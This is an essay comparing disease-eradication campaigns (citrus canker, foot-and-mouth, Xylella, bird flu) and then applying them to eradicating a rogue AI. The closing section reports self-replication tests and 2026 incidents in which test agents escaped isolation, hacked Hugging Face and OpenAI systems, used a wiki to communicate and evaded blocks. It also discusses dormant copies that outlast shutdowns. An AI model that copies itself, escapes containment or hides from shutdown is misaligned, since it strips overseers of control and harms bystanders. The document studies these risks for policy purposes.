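Some news reports misdescribed the estimate. The Produce News wrote that up to 220,000 acres could be infected, but *Citrus Squeeze* (Woods and Nordlie, 2006) quotes Bronson, the agriculture commissioner, as saying "infected and exposed". Most of the trees would have been healthy ones inside the circles. Gottwald and Irey used their second method to show how the total depended on the radius.

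| Cull radius | Commercial citrus condemned, whole state | Share of the state's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 38,494 acres | 6% |
| 500 feet | 69,524 acres | 11% |
| 1,000 feet | 101,931 acres | 16% |
| 1,900 feet | 158,794 acres | 25% |
| 3,000 feet | 218,896 acres | 34% |

Clearing another 168,000 to 220,000 acres would also have taken between two and a half and four and a half years at the rates crews had been working, and at least two more hurricane seasons would have passed in that time. The National Research Council's figures imply that crews had cleared about 48,000 acres in the year before Wilma, and Gottwald and Irey put the 2005 total at nearly 64,000.

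### The growers change their minds

State and federal officials gave these figures to the growers' associations in November and December 2005. An international workshop of canker researchers had already concluded that the disease was endemic in Florida. According to *Citrus industry felt the squeeze* (Christensen, 2006), some influential growers then pressed to end eradication, while others, whose groves canker had not reached, wanted to continue. The federal government also told growers that it could no longer promise compensation, which had been up to $9,000 an acre.

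The growers and agencies considered a shorter radius but rejected it because it would still remove too much of the industry, and would leave more infection behind, prolonging the campaign. Marty McKenna, president of the largest growers' organisation, said that after Hurricane Wilma, eradication "was more of a threat to the industry than canker" (Long, Caputo and Driscoll, 2006, *Storms spread disease too far, state concludes*).

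The US Department of Agriculture announced on 10 January 2006 that eradication was no longer scientifically feasible, according to the Federal Register's *Citrus Canker; Quarantine of the State of Florida* (2006). Many accounts date the announcement to 11 January, when Bronson made the decision public. Federal funding stopped at once, after totalling $36 million that financial year. On 3 May the Florida House voted unanimously to repeal the 1,900-foot rule.

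Homeowners welcomed the decision, but not all wanted the state to give up. *Too little, too late for treeless citrus lovers* (Piedra, Moskovitz and Nitze, 2006) reports that Sidney Tough of Hialeah, who had lost 54 trees, still thought the government was wrong to stop paying. Miguel Melgar, who had lost four, wanted crews to keep removing infected trees and leave the healthy ones alone.

### Lawsuits, storms or the radius

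Nat Roberts, who managed a grove near Loxahatchee, told Long and colleagues that homeowners' lawsuits had stopped the state when it was weeks away from eradicating canker. His argument has some merit, because a hurricane can only spread an infection that is already there, and canker kept spreading in south-east Florida during the court orders, although much of that spread had begun earlier. But the 2004 storms also spread canker from existing infections around Orlando and in Lee County. Orlando is more than 150 miles from Broward, much further than any storm was known to have carried the bacterium, so people had probably brought it there. If the lawsuits helped cause those outbreaks, they did so indirectly, by leaving more infected trees in Miami and Broward from which someone could carry canker north.

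There is stronger evidence that the storms ended the campaign. Officials had condemned some groves because of canker before 2004, but never on the scale that followed the storms. After Wilma, surveys found that about 75 per cent of Florida's commercial groves were within five miles of a known infection, a distance over which, according to the Federal Register, future storms could easily spread the disease. The storms also explain the timing, since growers had supported eradication through every earlier setback, including the loss of south Florida's lime industry.

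They don't fully explain the decision, however, because the programme had carried on after the 2004 hurricanes and growers had accepted the condemnation of 80,000 acres. The difference at the end of 2005 was the expected cost of finishing, which state officials estimated at $1.7 billion. By Bronson's count, that was more than three times what Florida and the federal government had spent over the previous ten years. (Gottwald and Irey put the earlier spending at nearly $1 billion, including compensation.) Much of the new cost would have been compensation, since 190,000 acres at $9,000 an acre comes to $1.7 billion.

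A rough calculation shows why officials might decline to pay. If canker would cost Florida L a year once it became endemic, and r is the interest rate, then avoiding that loss for ever is worth L/r. If eradication has a probability p of succeeding, and the cost C is the same either way, it is worth paying for only when

p × L/r > C

With C at $1.7 billion and r at 5 per cent, canker would have to cost at least $85 million a year for eradication to be worthwhile if it were certain to work, and $170 million if the chance were one in two. Florida's citrus crop was worth about $1.2 billion a year, so a loss of $170 million would be 14 per cent of its value. About 90 per cent of the crop went into juice, for which blemished peel hardly matters. Canker also makes fruit drop early, so a loss of that size is possible, but few people could have been confident of success after two such seasons.

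Christensen argues that the industry ended the programme because it was now losing its own groves. Gilbert, the homeowners' lawyer, called the industry's reversal hypocrisy. The best evidence for Christensen's view comes from Gottwald and Irey, who were working with the programme and write that officials thought it hazardous to continue without first agreeing how many acres the industry would accept losing. Nobody had set a similar limit for gardens. Growers who changed their minds were not necessarily hypocrites, because it makes little sense to destroy a quarter of the groves to protect groves. But homeowners could have said from the start that, for them, eradication was worse than the disease. They resisted for more than five years without persuading the state to abandon its radius, while the growers' objections helped to end the programme within about two months.

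The hurricanes most likely made eradication more expensive than anyone would pay for, and the 1,900-foot rule raised the price further. The lawsuits may have weakened the programme beforehand, but they did not decide its end. Even if no one had sued, there would still have been infected trees in several parts of the state when the hurricanes hit. Without the hurricanes, the state would probably have kept going in 2006, with the courts on its side and the growers still in favour.

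### Living with canker

Florida replaced eradication with the Citrus Health Response Program, a set of minimum standards for inspecting citrus, managing disease and training growers. The federal agency APHIS published a draft of the program in March 2006. Inspectors no longer surveyed often enough to say which areas were free of canker, so on 1 August APHIS put the whole state under quarantine. Growers could not send fresh fruit to other citrus-producing states, including California and Texas, and had to mark this restriction on their boxes. Fruit that didn't qualify for sale elsewhere in the country could still be exported if it went straight to a port in sealed containers.

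Acquaye, Alston and colleagues (2006), in *Hurricanes and Invasive Species*, name lower yields and the closure of some export markets as the two main losses from canker. Growers limit the yield losses with windbreaks, leafminer control and copper sprays, usually applied about every three weeks while the fruit is young. Copper protects new growth but does not cure infected trees, so growers must spray every year. Growers who sell fresh grapefruit bear most of this cost, while many juice growers can tolerate some canker. The European Union, an important market for Florida's grapefruit, required growers to show that fruit came from groves without symptoms.

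The shift moved much of the burden of control from taxpayers and homeowners to growers, who benefit from that control. Homeowners could now leave infected trees alone. Bronson had at first said that the state would continue to cut down infected trees, but APHIS removed the general requirement to do so from its quarantine rules.

By 2010 APHIS had lifted its restrictions on sending Florida's fresh fruit to other citrus states, having found that commercially packed fruit was not an important means of spreading canker, the National Research Council reports. Losing access to those markets had been one of the main drawbacks of living with the disease, and so one reason to eradicate it. If the government had reached this finding ten years earlier, the case for felling garden trees would have been weaker. But much of the evidence came later, and some foreign buyers kept their own rules.

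Comparing Florida's harvests before and after 2006 can't show whether giving up was right. Inspectors had found citrus greening in the state in 2005, while the canker programme was still running. In 2006 The Scientist's *Pathogens put squeeze on Florida citrus industry* described greening as potentially more devastating than canker. Greening eventually kills or ruins the tree, and Florida's orange harvest has since fallen by more than 90%. Hurricanes, falling demand for juice and the sale of land for housing also contributed, and nobody can confidently separate out canker's share of the loss. Even if Florida had spent $1.7 billion and eradicated canker, greening would probably have destroyed most of the groves saved.

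### Britain finished with an incomplete cull

Britain had also relaxed its culling rules under pressure, exempting some cattle after the publicity over the calf Phoenix, but it still eradicated foot-and-mouth disease. According to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, the epidemic lasted 221 days, one day less than Britain's previous major one in 1967–68. The inquiry judged that culling apparently healthy animals, though unpopular, helped control the disease.

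Total cost cannot be the main reason the outcomes differed. The inquiry puts the cost of Britain's epidemic at over £8 billion, far more than Florida spent. But when British ministers made their concession in April 2001, cases had been falling for three weeks, so they could expect the remaining cost to be much smaller than what they had already spent, whereas Florida's officials could expect it to be much larger.

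The virus was also easier to eradicate. Vets could detect infection in the exempt cattle by inspecting them, and blood tests revealed which healthy-looking sheep flocks had had the virus. Officials used a testing programme to find the last pockets of infection. Wildlife did not keep reintroducing the disease. Some people reported sick deer, but all 400 deer samples tested negative. Britain could tolerate missing some farms because each remaining case led to fewer than one new case on average and few new infections arrived from outside.

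The National Farmers' Union, the main farmers' organisation, also kept supporting eradication. It objected to killing Phoenix, but its members wanted their export markets back. Florida's growers had wanted the same until the campaign threatened them more than canker did.

### Xylella in Puglia

The loss of olive trees in Puglia, in the heel of Italy, is the closest European parallel to Florida. The bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* blocks the vessels that move water through a plant, and sap-feeding insects called spittlebugs carry it from tree to tree. An infected olive tree can spread it for months before its leaves scorch and its branches die, and there is no cure. Some of the trees are centuries old, and their owners were as attached to them as many Floridians were to the trees in their gardens.

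People sometimes say that protests and prosecutors stopped the eradication of Xylella. The order of events contradicts part of this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | Authorities confirm Xylella in olive groves near Gallipoli, in the province of Lecce |
| February 2015 | Italy declares an emergency and appoints Giuseppe Silletti, a forestry police commander, to lead the response |
| April 2015 | Protesters try to stop crews felling olives at Oria, in the neighbouring province of Brindisi |
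| May 2015 | The European Commission orders the removal of all host plants within 100 metres of an infected one, but allows Italy to contain the disease in Lecce instead of eradicating it |
| December 2015 | Prosecutors in Lecce seize the trees marked for felling and place Silletti and several scientists under investigation |
| June 2016 | The European Union's Court of Justice upholds the 100-metre rule |
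| July 2016 | The prosecutors release the trees |
| September 2019 | The same court finds that Italy had failed to remove infected trees promptly in the containment zone |

The Commission gave up eradication in Lecce seven months before the prosecutors' seizure, so the seizure cannot have caused that decision. Protests had begun by then, but Xylella was already established across much of the province, which was reason enough to give up. It had probably been there for years before anyone identified it.

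The seizure could have affected the next stage, in which Italy was supposed to remove infected trees in a strip 20 kilometres wide along the northern edge of the infected zone and clear all host plants around any case beyond it. Felling stopped for about seven months, and Silletti resigned. The disease has since moved north through the provinces of Brindisi and Taranto and into Bari. The seizure explains only part of this advance, because cars also spread the disease by carrying insects, and the court blamed Italy for delays that went beyond the prosecutors' order. In 2019 a judge closed the prosecutors' case without a trial.

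Later European rules halved the clearance radius to 50 metres, which cut the clearance area around each infected tree to a quarter of its former size. This compromise kept eradication as the goal for new outbreaks, while Lecce remained under containment.

### Bird flu persists without much resistance

Avian influenza also tests the claim, because few owners have fought eradication and it still has not succeeded. In late 2026 Britain, the European Union and the United States still killed every bird on an infected farm. Britain confirmed two more outbreaks on 25 November, near Leominster and Frodsham, bringing the season's total to 18, according to FarmingUK's *Bird flu strikes two more poultry farms* (2026). Officials set up a protection zone with a three-kilometre radius and a surveillance zone with a ten-kilometre radius around each. Since mid-November farmers in England have also had to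 keep their birds indoors.

The European Commission's disease database had recorded 346 bird flu outbreaks on commercial farms in 17 countries by 18 November 2026, compared with 729 in all of 2025, according to BolNews. *Hollanda'da kuş gribi salgınları nedeniyle ülke çapında karantina kararı alındı*, from the Turkish news service TRT Haber, reported in late October that more than 210 million birds had died or been killed in the United States since February 2022. An outbreak at an Illinois egg farm that week affected another 934,600.

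Avian influenza persists mostly because of wild birds. They can carry the virus without signs of illness and bring it to new areas as they migrate, according to APHIS's *Detections of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Wild Birds*. In the canker model of Cunniffe and colleagues, ε represents infection arriving from outside. For poultry, ε is large every spring and autumn. Nobody can cull the world's wild ducks and geese, so new cases would continue to appear even if officials stopped all spread between farms.

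Governments keep killing flocks because it removes a large source of virus, protects neighbouring farms and workers, and restores trade. Under international rules, a country can declare itself free of the disease in poultry 28 days after killing its last infected flock and disinfecting the premises, provided its surveillance finds no more infected poultry. It can therefore regain disease-free status repeatedly without ever getting rid of the virus. In practice, officials are managing an endemic disease with the methods of eradication. Money helps persuade owners to cooperate, and USDA says it has paid more than $70 million to support egg-laying flocks since raising its compensation rates in February 2025.

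The policy of sparing neighbours' flocks also has critics. ProPublica analysed an outbreak on poultry farms in the American Midwest and concluded that wind could have helped carry the virus between farms, a route the Department of Agriculture had not investigated. If wind often spreads the virus, some neighbouring flocks will catch it before officials can kill the infected flock. Officials would then have to choose between killing apparently healthy flocks, as Britain did with livestock in 2001, and protecting them some other way.

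### Vaccination instead of slaughter

Vaccination can slow an infection without destroying healthy hosts. A vaccine that stops enough of the exposed animals from catching the disease or passing it on raises f in the earlier condition for control, R × (1 − f) < 1, as culling does, but the owner keeps the animal. Florida never had this choice because there is no such vaccine for citrus canker. Vaccines do exist for foot-and-mouth disease and bird flu, and trade has been the main obstacle to using them.

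Blood tests look for antibodies, and vaccinated animals have them too. In 2001 importing countries accepted no test that could reliably distinguish a vaccinated herd from an infected one. Under the international rules at the time, a country that had killed its infected animals could apply to regain its disease-free status after three months. If it had also vaccinated and kept the vaccinated animals alive, it had to wait twelve months.

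Britain's plan to vaccinate cattle in Cumbria lapsed largely because farmers' unions and parts of the food industry opposed it. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry found that the disease had also passed its peak by the time the government agreed to the plan. Farmers feared that buyers would refuse their milk and meat or pay less for them. For a farmer whose herd escaped both disease and cull, vaccination would have meant a longer export ban and no compensation. Farmers who were about to lose healthy herds would have benefited, but they did not make the decision.

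The Dutch did vaccinate, because soon after confirming their first case on 21 March 2001 they found more infected farms than they could clear quickly. They vaccinated animals around those farms to slow the virus, then killed the vaccinated animals too so that the country could return to export markets within months. The epidemic ended after about a month and 26 infected farms, but officials emptied some 1,800 farms and killed about 260,000 animals. That is about 70 farms for every infected one, compared with about five in Britain. Vaccination gave officials more time and may have saved many other herds. In the village of Kootwijkerbroek, where farmers doubted that the first case was real, riot police had to clear the way for the cull.

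In 2002, international rules cut the waiting period from twelve months to six for countries that vaccinate against foot-and-mouth and keep the animals, provided that tests find no infection. Sparing healthy animals now delays exports less, but the wait is still three months longer than if the animals are killed, which matters to exporters.

French officials killed more than 20 million poultry to control bird flu in the winter of 2021–22. Since October 2023, France has required vaccination of ducks on farms with more than 250 birds. In 2025–26, which the industry describes as its hardest season for pressure from wild birds, France had 121 outbreaks and culled about 1.7 million birds, according to The Poultry Site's *Bird flu vaccination gains ground worldwide, WEO meeting hears* (2026). Analysts traced more than 40 separate arrivals of the virus to wild birds. Where ducks had been vaccinated,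 officials killed only the birds on infected sites, without the wider preventive culls France had used before.

These results come from Marie Laborde, deputy director of the trade body for foie gras producers, who has an interest in the programme's success. Her estimate that vaccination prevented 96 per cent of outbreaks in 2023–24 comes from a model, and bird flu was also milder across Europe that winter. She also says that outbreaks in unvaccinated regions resembled those of past crisis years, which is better evidence because vaccinated and unvaccinated flocks faced the virus in the same seasons. Vaccinated flocks still caught the virus, however, and immunity began to fade after about six weeks, so farmers had to add a third injection.

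The United States restricted imports of French poultry when France began vaccinating its ducks, and American producers fear the same treatment. Members of Congress warned the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, that vaccinating any kind of poultry would "jeopardize the entire export market", according to Farm Policy News. They feared that if an egg-laying hen in Michigan were vaccinated, foreign buyers might refuse an unvaccinated chicken from Mississippi. The poultry exporters' association shares this concern and says importers worry that vaccines can hide the virus, according to Agri-Pulse's *Industry divided on using vaccine to fight bird flu*.

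The industry is divided over vaccines. Egg and turkey producers have lost many of their birds and strongly support vaccines, while producers of meat chickens have lost fewer and depend more on exports. In March 2025 Rollins called vaccines "off the table", according to Agri-Pulse's *USDA backs off on vaccines for HPAI*. The department then drafted a strategy, and Baldwin (2025), a senator from Wisconsin, urged it to combine targeted vaccination with action on trade barriers. In the spring of 2026 the United States still had not approved vaccination, but officials were exploring a phased pilot for laying hens and meat turkeys, according to WOAH's *HPAI update for GF TADS* (2026). In November the department was still paying for basic development, with a grant of nearly $2 million to researchers in Louisiana, according to High Plains Journal's *LSU Vet Med researcher awarded nearly $2 million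 grant* (2026).

Egg producers could gain from a vaccine even if exports fell, but meat-chicken producers would bear much of the trade loss. A government could offer to compensate the exporters, or negotiate with importers before vaccinating, as Baldwin proposed. Until it does one of these, the producers who would lose the most exports have good reason to prefer killing other farmers' flocks to vaccinating.

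## What eradicating a rogue AI would destroy or shut down

Nobody has yet had to eradicate a rogue AI, so the evidence on what outsiders would lose comes from laboratory tests, a few policy papers, and incidents in 2026 in which AI systems broke out of test environments.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who can read the file that holds them can copy it. Running a copy also takes some software and a machine with enough memory, usually a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs but a few are enough to run it. It puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

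A rogue AI could have several kinds of host. It might stay in its developer's data centre, rent servers from a cloud company, break into the servers of firms or universities, or spread to personal computers. Outside the developer's data centre, the machines would belong to people who had no part in making the AI. Other customers may also be using a rented server at the same time as the AI.

Barnett writes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. An AI that needed thousands of GPUs would probably have to run there. If it could run on a single GPU, it would have many more possible hosts, and most of their owners would be bystanders.

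### How far copying has gone in tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. Researchers have seen models do this, but only on machines the researchers had set up for that purpose.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The best openly available model, from the Qwen family, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, although it installed a copy of a Qwen model because it has no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent.

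In another test, the researchers gave a single instruction to a Qwen model on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it.

These results fall well short of a rogue AI. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, and the researchers told the model which machine to attack. The targets also needed suitable GPUs, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding and breaking into such servers. But the smaller Qwen models they used are already small enough to run on a top gaming GPU, so some home computers could become hosts.

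The models were also following instructions. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under task pressure, on a system they could already access.

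### Why officials might disable clean machines

A clean machine, the equivalent of a healthy host, is one on which nobody has found a copy, though a few might hold one.

Copying leaves traces, such as large file transfers and unusual GPU use. These can be hard to spot because companies that work with AI move model files and start AI servers every day, and the models in the tests did not all make copies in the same way. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant cited by Air and colleagues. If each copy made only one more at the pace of the four-server test, and there were always suitable targets, the chain would reach nearly 270 machines in ten days.

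Officials could not trust software on a suspect machine to show whether the machine was clean. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory study of an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, that was able to spread between machines. The agent changed its own code several times after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. The researchers assumed that it could tamper with any protection on the machine where it ran, so they kept their safeguards outside that machine. Officials would likewise have to inspect each suspect machine from outside, which requires access to it.

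Even a good test would lead officials to disable many clean machines. Suppose a million machines share a flaw that the AI can exploit, and a thousand of them hold a copy. If a test detects 95 per cent of the copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean machines, officials would disable 950 infected machines and 9,990 clean ones, and 50 copies would survive. About 91 per cent of the disabled machines would be clean, which is higher than the share of uninfected farms among those Britain emptied in 2001. Under the condition R × (1 − f) < 1, catching 95 per cent of copies in time is enough to stop the spread only if each copy would otherwise make fewer than 20 more. At the pace of the four-server test, one copy could make 20 in about 18 hours.

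Officials in Florida and Britain used physical distance to decide what to destroy, but distance would not help officials choose which machines to disable, because the Qwen copies moved between continents in under an hour. The closest equivalent to a neighbouring farm is a machine that shares a network, a password or a software flaw with an infected one.

After researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, US agencies told organisations to patch their systems immediately or take them offline, according to *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an alarmed commentary on AI in AND Magazine. The advice applied to every vulnerable system, whether or not anyone had broken into it. The agencies were not fighting a rogue AI, but a list of vulnerable machines would be an obvious place to start if they were.

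### Cleaning, switching off and destroying

When a crew fells an infected tree, it removes the bacterium, takes the tree out of use and destroys the owner's property, all at once. Slaughter does the same to a herd. With computers, officials could do these things separately:

- Cleaning a machine means erasing everything on it and reinstalling software from a trusted source. The owner keeps the machine but loses its use for some hours, along with any data that has no safe backup.
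- Switching a machine off, or disconnecting it from the network, stops a copy from spreading but leaves it on the disk. The owner keeps everything, but the cost grows every day.
- Destroying a machine removes the copy and the owner's property together.

Cleaning would do the least harm to owners of uninfected machines. But someone has to reach each machine to clean it, and copies of the AI on other machines could spread in the meantime. Officials would therefore probably begin by switching off many more machines than they eventually cleaned.

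In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly distinguishes containment, which stops the AI, from threat neutralization, which removes it. He argues that lifting containment without neutralization "resets the clock". A copy left on a disk can run again once the power and the network return. He adds that an AI expecting a shutdown might leave dormant copies, or pieces of them, on ordinary people's devices and wait for restrictions to ease.

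A copy of a rogue AI can sit unused on a disk for years without giving any sign, so waiting would prove much less than it does with canker, which usually produces visible symptoms eventually.

Gruetzemacher thinks the surest remedy is to replace the network and computing equipment altogether. This would mean destroying or discarding an enormous number of clean machines, and he doubts that any government would do it unless the damage was close to threatening human survival. The alternative is to leave the machines disconnected indefinitely, which for many owners would be nearly as bad.

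Switching machines off for a long time can cost more than destroying them. If a day without the machine costs its owner d, cleaning costs c, and officials keep it off for T days before cleaning it, the owner loses

d × T + c

With d at $50 and c at $200, the loss passes the price of a new $1,500 machine after 26 days. After that, the owner would have been better off losing the machine on the first day and replacing it, if the data were safe and shops still had machines to sell. Britain's movement restrictions had a similar effect on some farmers in 2001.

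Cleaning every known host would not show that the AI was gone. According to Barnett, verifying that someone has deleted every copy of a model is an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and a developer or a foreign government could keep one while claiming to have deleted them all.

### What containment cost at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on machines that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish by themselves.

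Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' first recorded action to 9 July. They entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

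Containment appears to have disrupted outsiders very little. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, product function or service availability, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own servers, and OpenAI could stop the test in which the models were running, so neither had to switch off an outsider's computer.

OpenAI has an interest in playing down the damage. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July, ten days after the agents' first recorded action and six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. If the agents had installed working copies of themselves elsewhere during those ten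 days, shutting down the test would not have ended the incident.

Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents took over a big part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Owning the machines makes containment easy for a developer only while it can still control them.

Later incidents involved bystanders' websites. In September 2026, researchers reported finding 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). The agents had been using the site to communicate. Deleting the posts would have done the owner little harm, but taking the wiki offline to stop the agents from communicating there would also have harmed its ordinary readers.

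In October about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential data. Trajectory Labs, the company running the experiment, had given them an impossible task and told them never to stop. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, when the company moved the test to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server and reconnected, and when it blocked direct access, they tried other routes. Blocking individual routes was therefore a weak form of containment. Stopping the agents where they ran was simpler, and the experimenters could do it because they were running them.

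### From one building to the power grid

If the AI had spread beyond its developer's machines, officials would have to consider measures that affect outsiders. Gruetzemacher sorts these into three classes by severity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, assesses three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. The table combines both sets.

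| Measure | What happens to machines | Who outside would lose | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one facility (Class 0) | Switched off or disconnected | That facility's customers | Ends the incident if no copy has left |
| Closing cloud regions, data centres or networks (Class 1) | Switched off or disconnected | Everyone who uses those services | Contains copies that authorities can reach |
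| Shutting down power and production (Class 2) | Switched off | Possibly billions of people | Copies can restart when power returns |
| Counter-AI programs | Invaded, possibly cleaned | Owners of every machine the programs enter | Might remove copies; nobody has built one for this purpose |
| Global internet shutdown | Disconnected | Anyone who depends on online services | Slows its spread and removes nothing |
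| Electromagnetic pulse | Some destroyed | Everyone beneath the pulse | Highly uncertain |

Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that had escaped one data centre would probably be in more than two or three, so officials would have to go from closing one building to restricting whole clouds or networks. Class 1 also assumes that the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can find and control. If copies were running on consumer devices, closing data centres would hurt their customers and leave those copies running.

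Class 2 would also stop many of those copies, but cutting electricity to whole regions would disrupt medical care and supplies of food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future. His paper proposes categories but does not estimate how many people would die or how long the power would have to stay off.

He suggests taking a measure when the AI's damage reaches roughly the level of harm that the measure itself would cause. That threshold is too low when officials are unsure of their facts. Let H be the further harm the AI would do if left alone, v the probability that a rogue AI really is responsible, and w the probability that the shutdown would stop it. If the shutdown costs C, it is worth carrying out only when

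v × w × H > C

If v is one half and w is one quarter, the harm avoided must be more than eight times the cost of the shutdown.

Officials may not know whether a rogue AI caused a failure. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, although Mullin was almost certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, investigators instead pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. If officials had shut down networks because of the rumour, they would have disabled clean machines to stop an AI that was not involved.

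Gruetzemacher proposes automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too quickly for people to follow. They would work like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. Operators could reset them quickly, so a false alarm would do relatively little harm. He does not think they suit Class 2, where a false alarm could be a catastrophe.

He also wants governments to build up food supplies, medical stocks and backup power in advance. This would reduce the harm to bystanders and, as he intends, make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. Better preparation could therefore lead to more frequent but less harmful shutdowns.

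The main argument on the other side is the danger of delay. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. IBTimes UK reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His prediction goes far beyond what the self-replication tests have shown. If he is right, though, the hosts would be ordinary people's computers by the time officials were sure of the facts, and Class 1 measures don't reach those well.

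### Vermeer's three worldwide options

Vermeer considers only the most extreme case, in which the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He finds none of the three measures reliable.

A nuclear warhead exploding in space would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which would cause a surge of voltage in wires and circuits on the ground. Equipment attached to long cables would be damaged most. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would be strong over only about 100,000 of them. Creating a strong field over a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take roughly 150 explosions, and the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100.

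A nuclear electromagnetic pulse could do more damage to bystanders than to the AI. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Homes have less protection, and the pulse could wreck the electricity grid. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

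Vermeer notes that if officials knew which data centres held the copies, they could cut the power there. The pulse is worth considering only when they do not know, and then most of the machines it destroyed would not hold a copy.

Shutting down the internet wouldn't destroy any machines, but Vermeer expects it would cause massive economic harm and serious harm to people, because banking, traffic control, emergency services and much industrial equipment depend on it. A full shutdown may also be impossible, because the internet has more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic.

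Another possibility is to disable the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the central ones, nine of them based in the United States, so the US government might be able to act quickly. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, while most people would be unable to find websites after about a day, when saved copies of the directory expired. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI in place, and officials would have to organise the removal of those copies without the internet.

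Counter-AI programs might clean machines without destroying them. Vermeer describes two kinds:

- "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. They would not remove it, and they would slow down clean machines as well.
- A "hunter/killer" AI would enter infected machines and delete the rogue AI.

Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI would both have to break into privately owned machines, and the owner of a clean machine might find the vermin harder to remove than the people fighting the AI had expected. Vermeer treats an off switch as optional, because the rogue AI might find and exploit it. A hunter/killer might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too, although its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for power. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely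 to work than the other two measures but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them after containment to remove what was left.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to a single data centre, and anything that would require long negotiation with other countries. His conclusion that nothing works reliably therefore applies to one country acting alone in a hurry. He argues that countries that had planned together could respond locally with less damage. Some rehearsal has begun, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants, playing senior US officials, had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

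Gruetzemacher's paper does not provide an independent check on Vermeer's. He reviewed it before publication, and his own framework builds on it.

### Knowing where the machines are

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that governments should be able to halt AI development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they consider what governments could prepare in advance. They write that shutting down an AI confined to data centres in an emergency is technically fairly simple, but they are not sure that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. As last resorts, they suggest studying power cuts to parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic weapons and "pervasive cyber weapons", all of which would also affect machines the AI had not infected.

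They would therefore reduce the number of possible hosts beforehand. Governments would track AI chips from the factory, gather them into registered data centres and inspect those centres. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities so that an AI could not easily rent servers. If such a system worked, officials could switch off known data centres and leave households alone.

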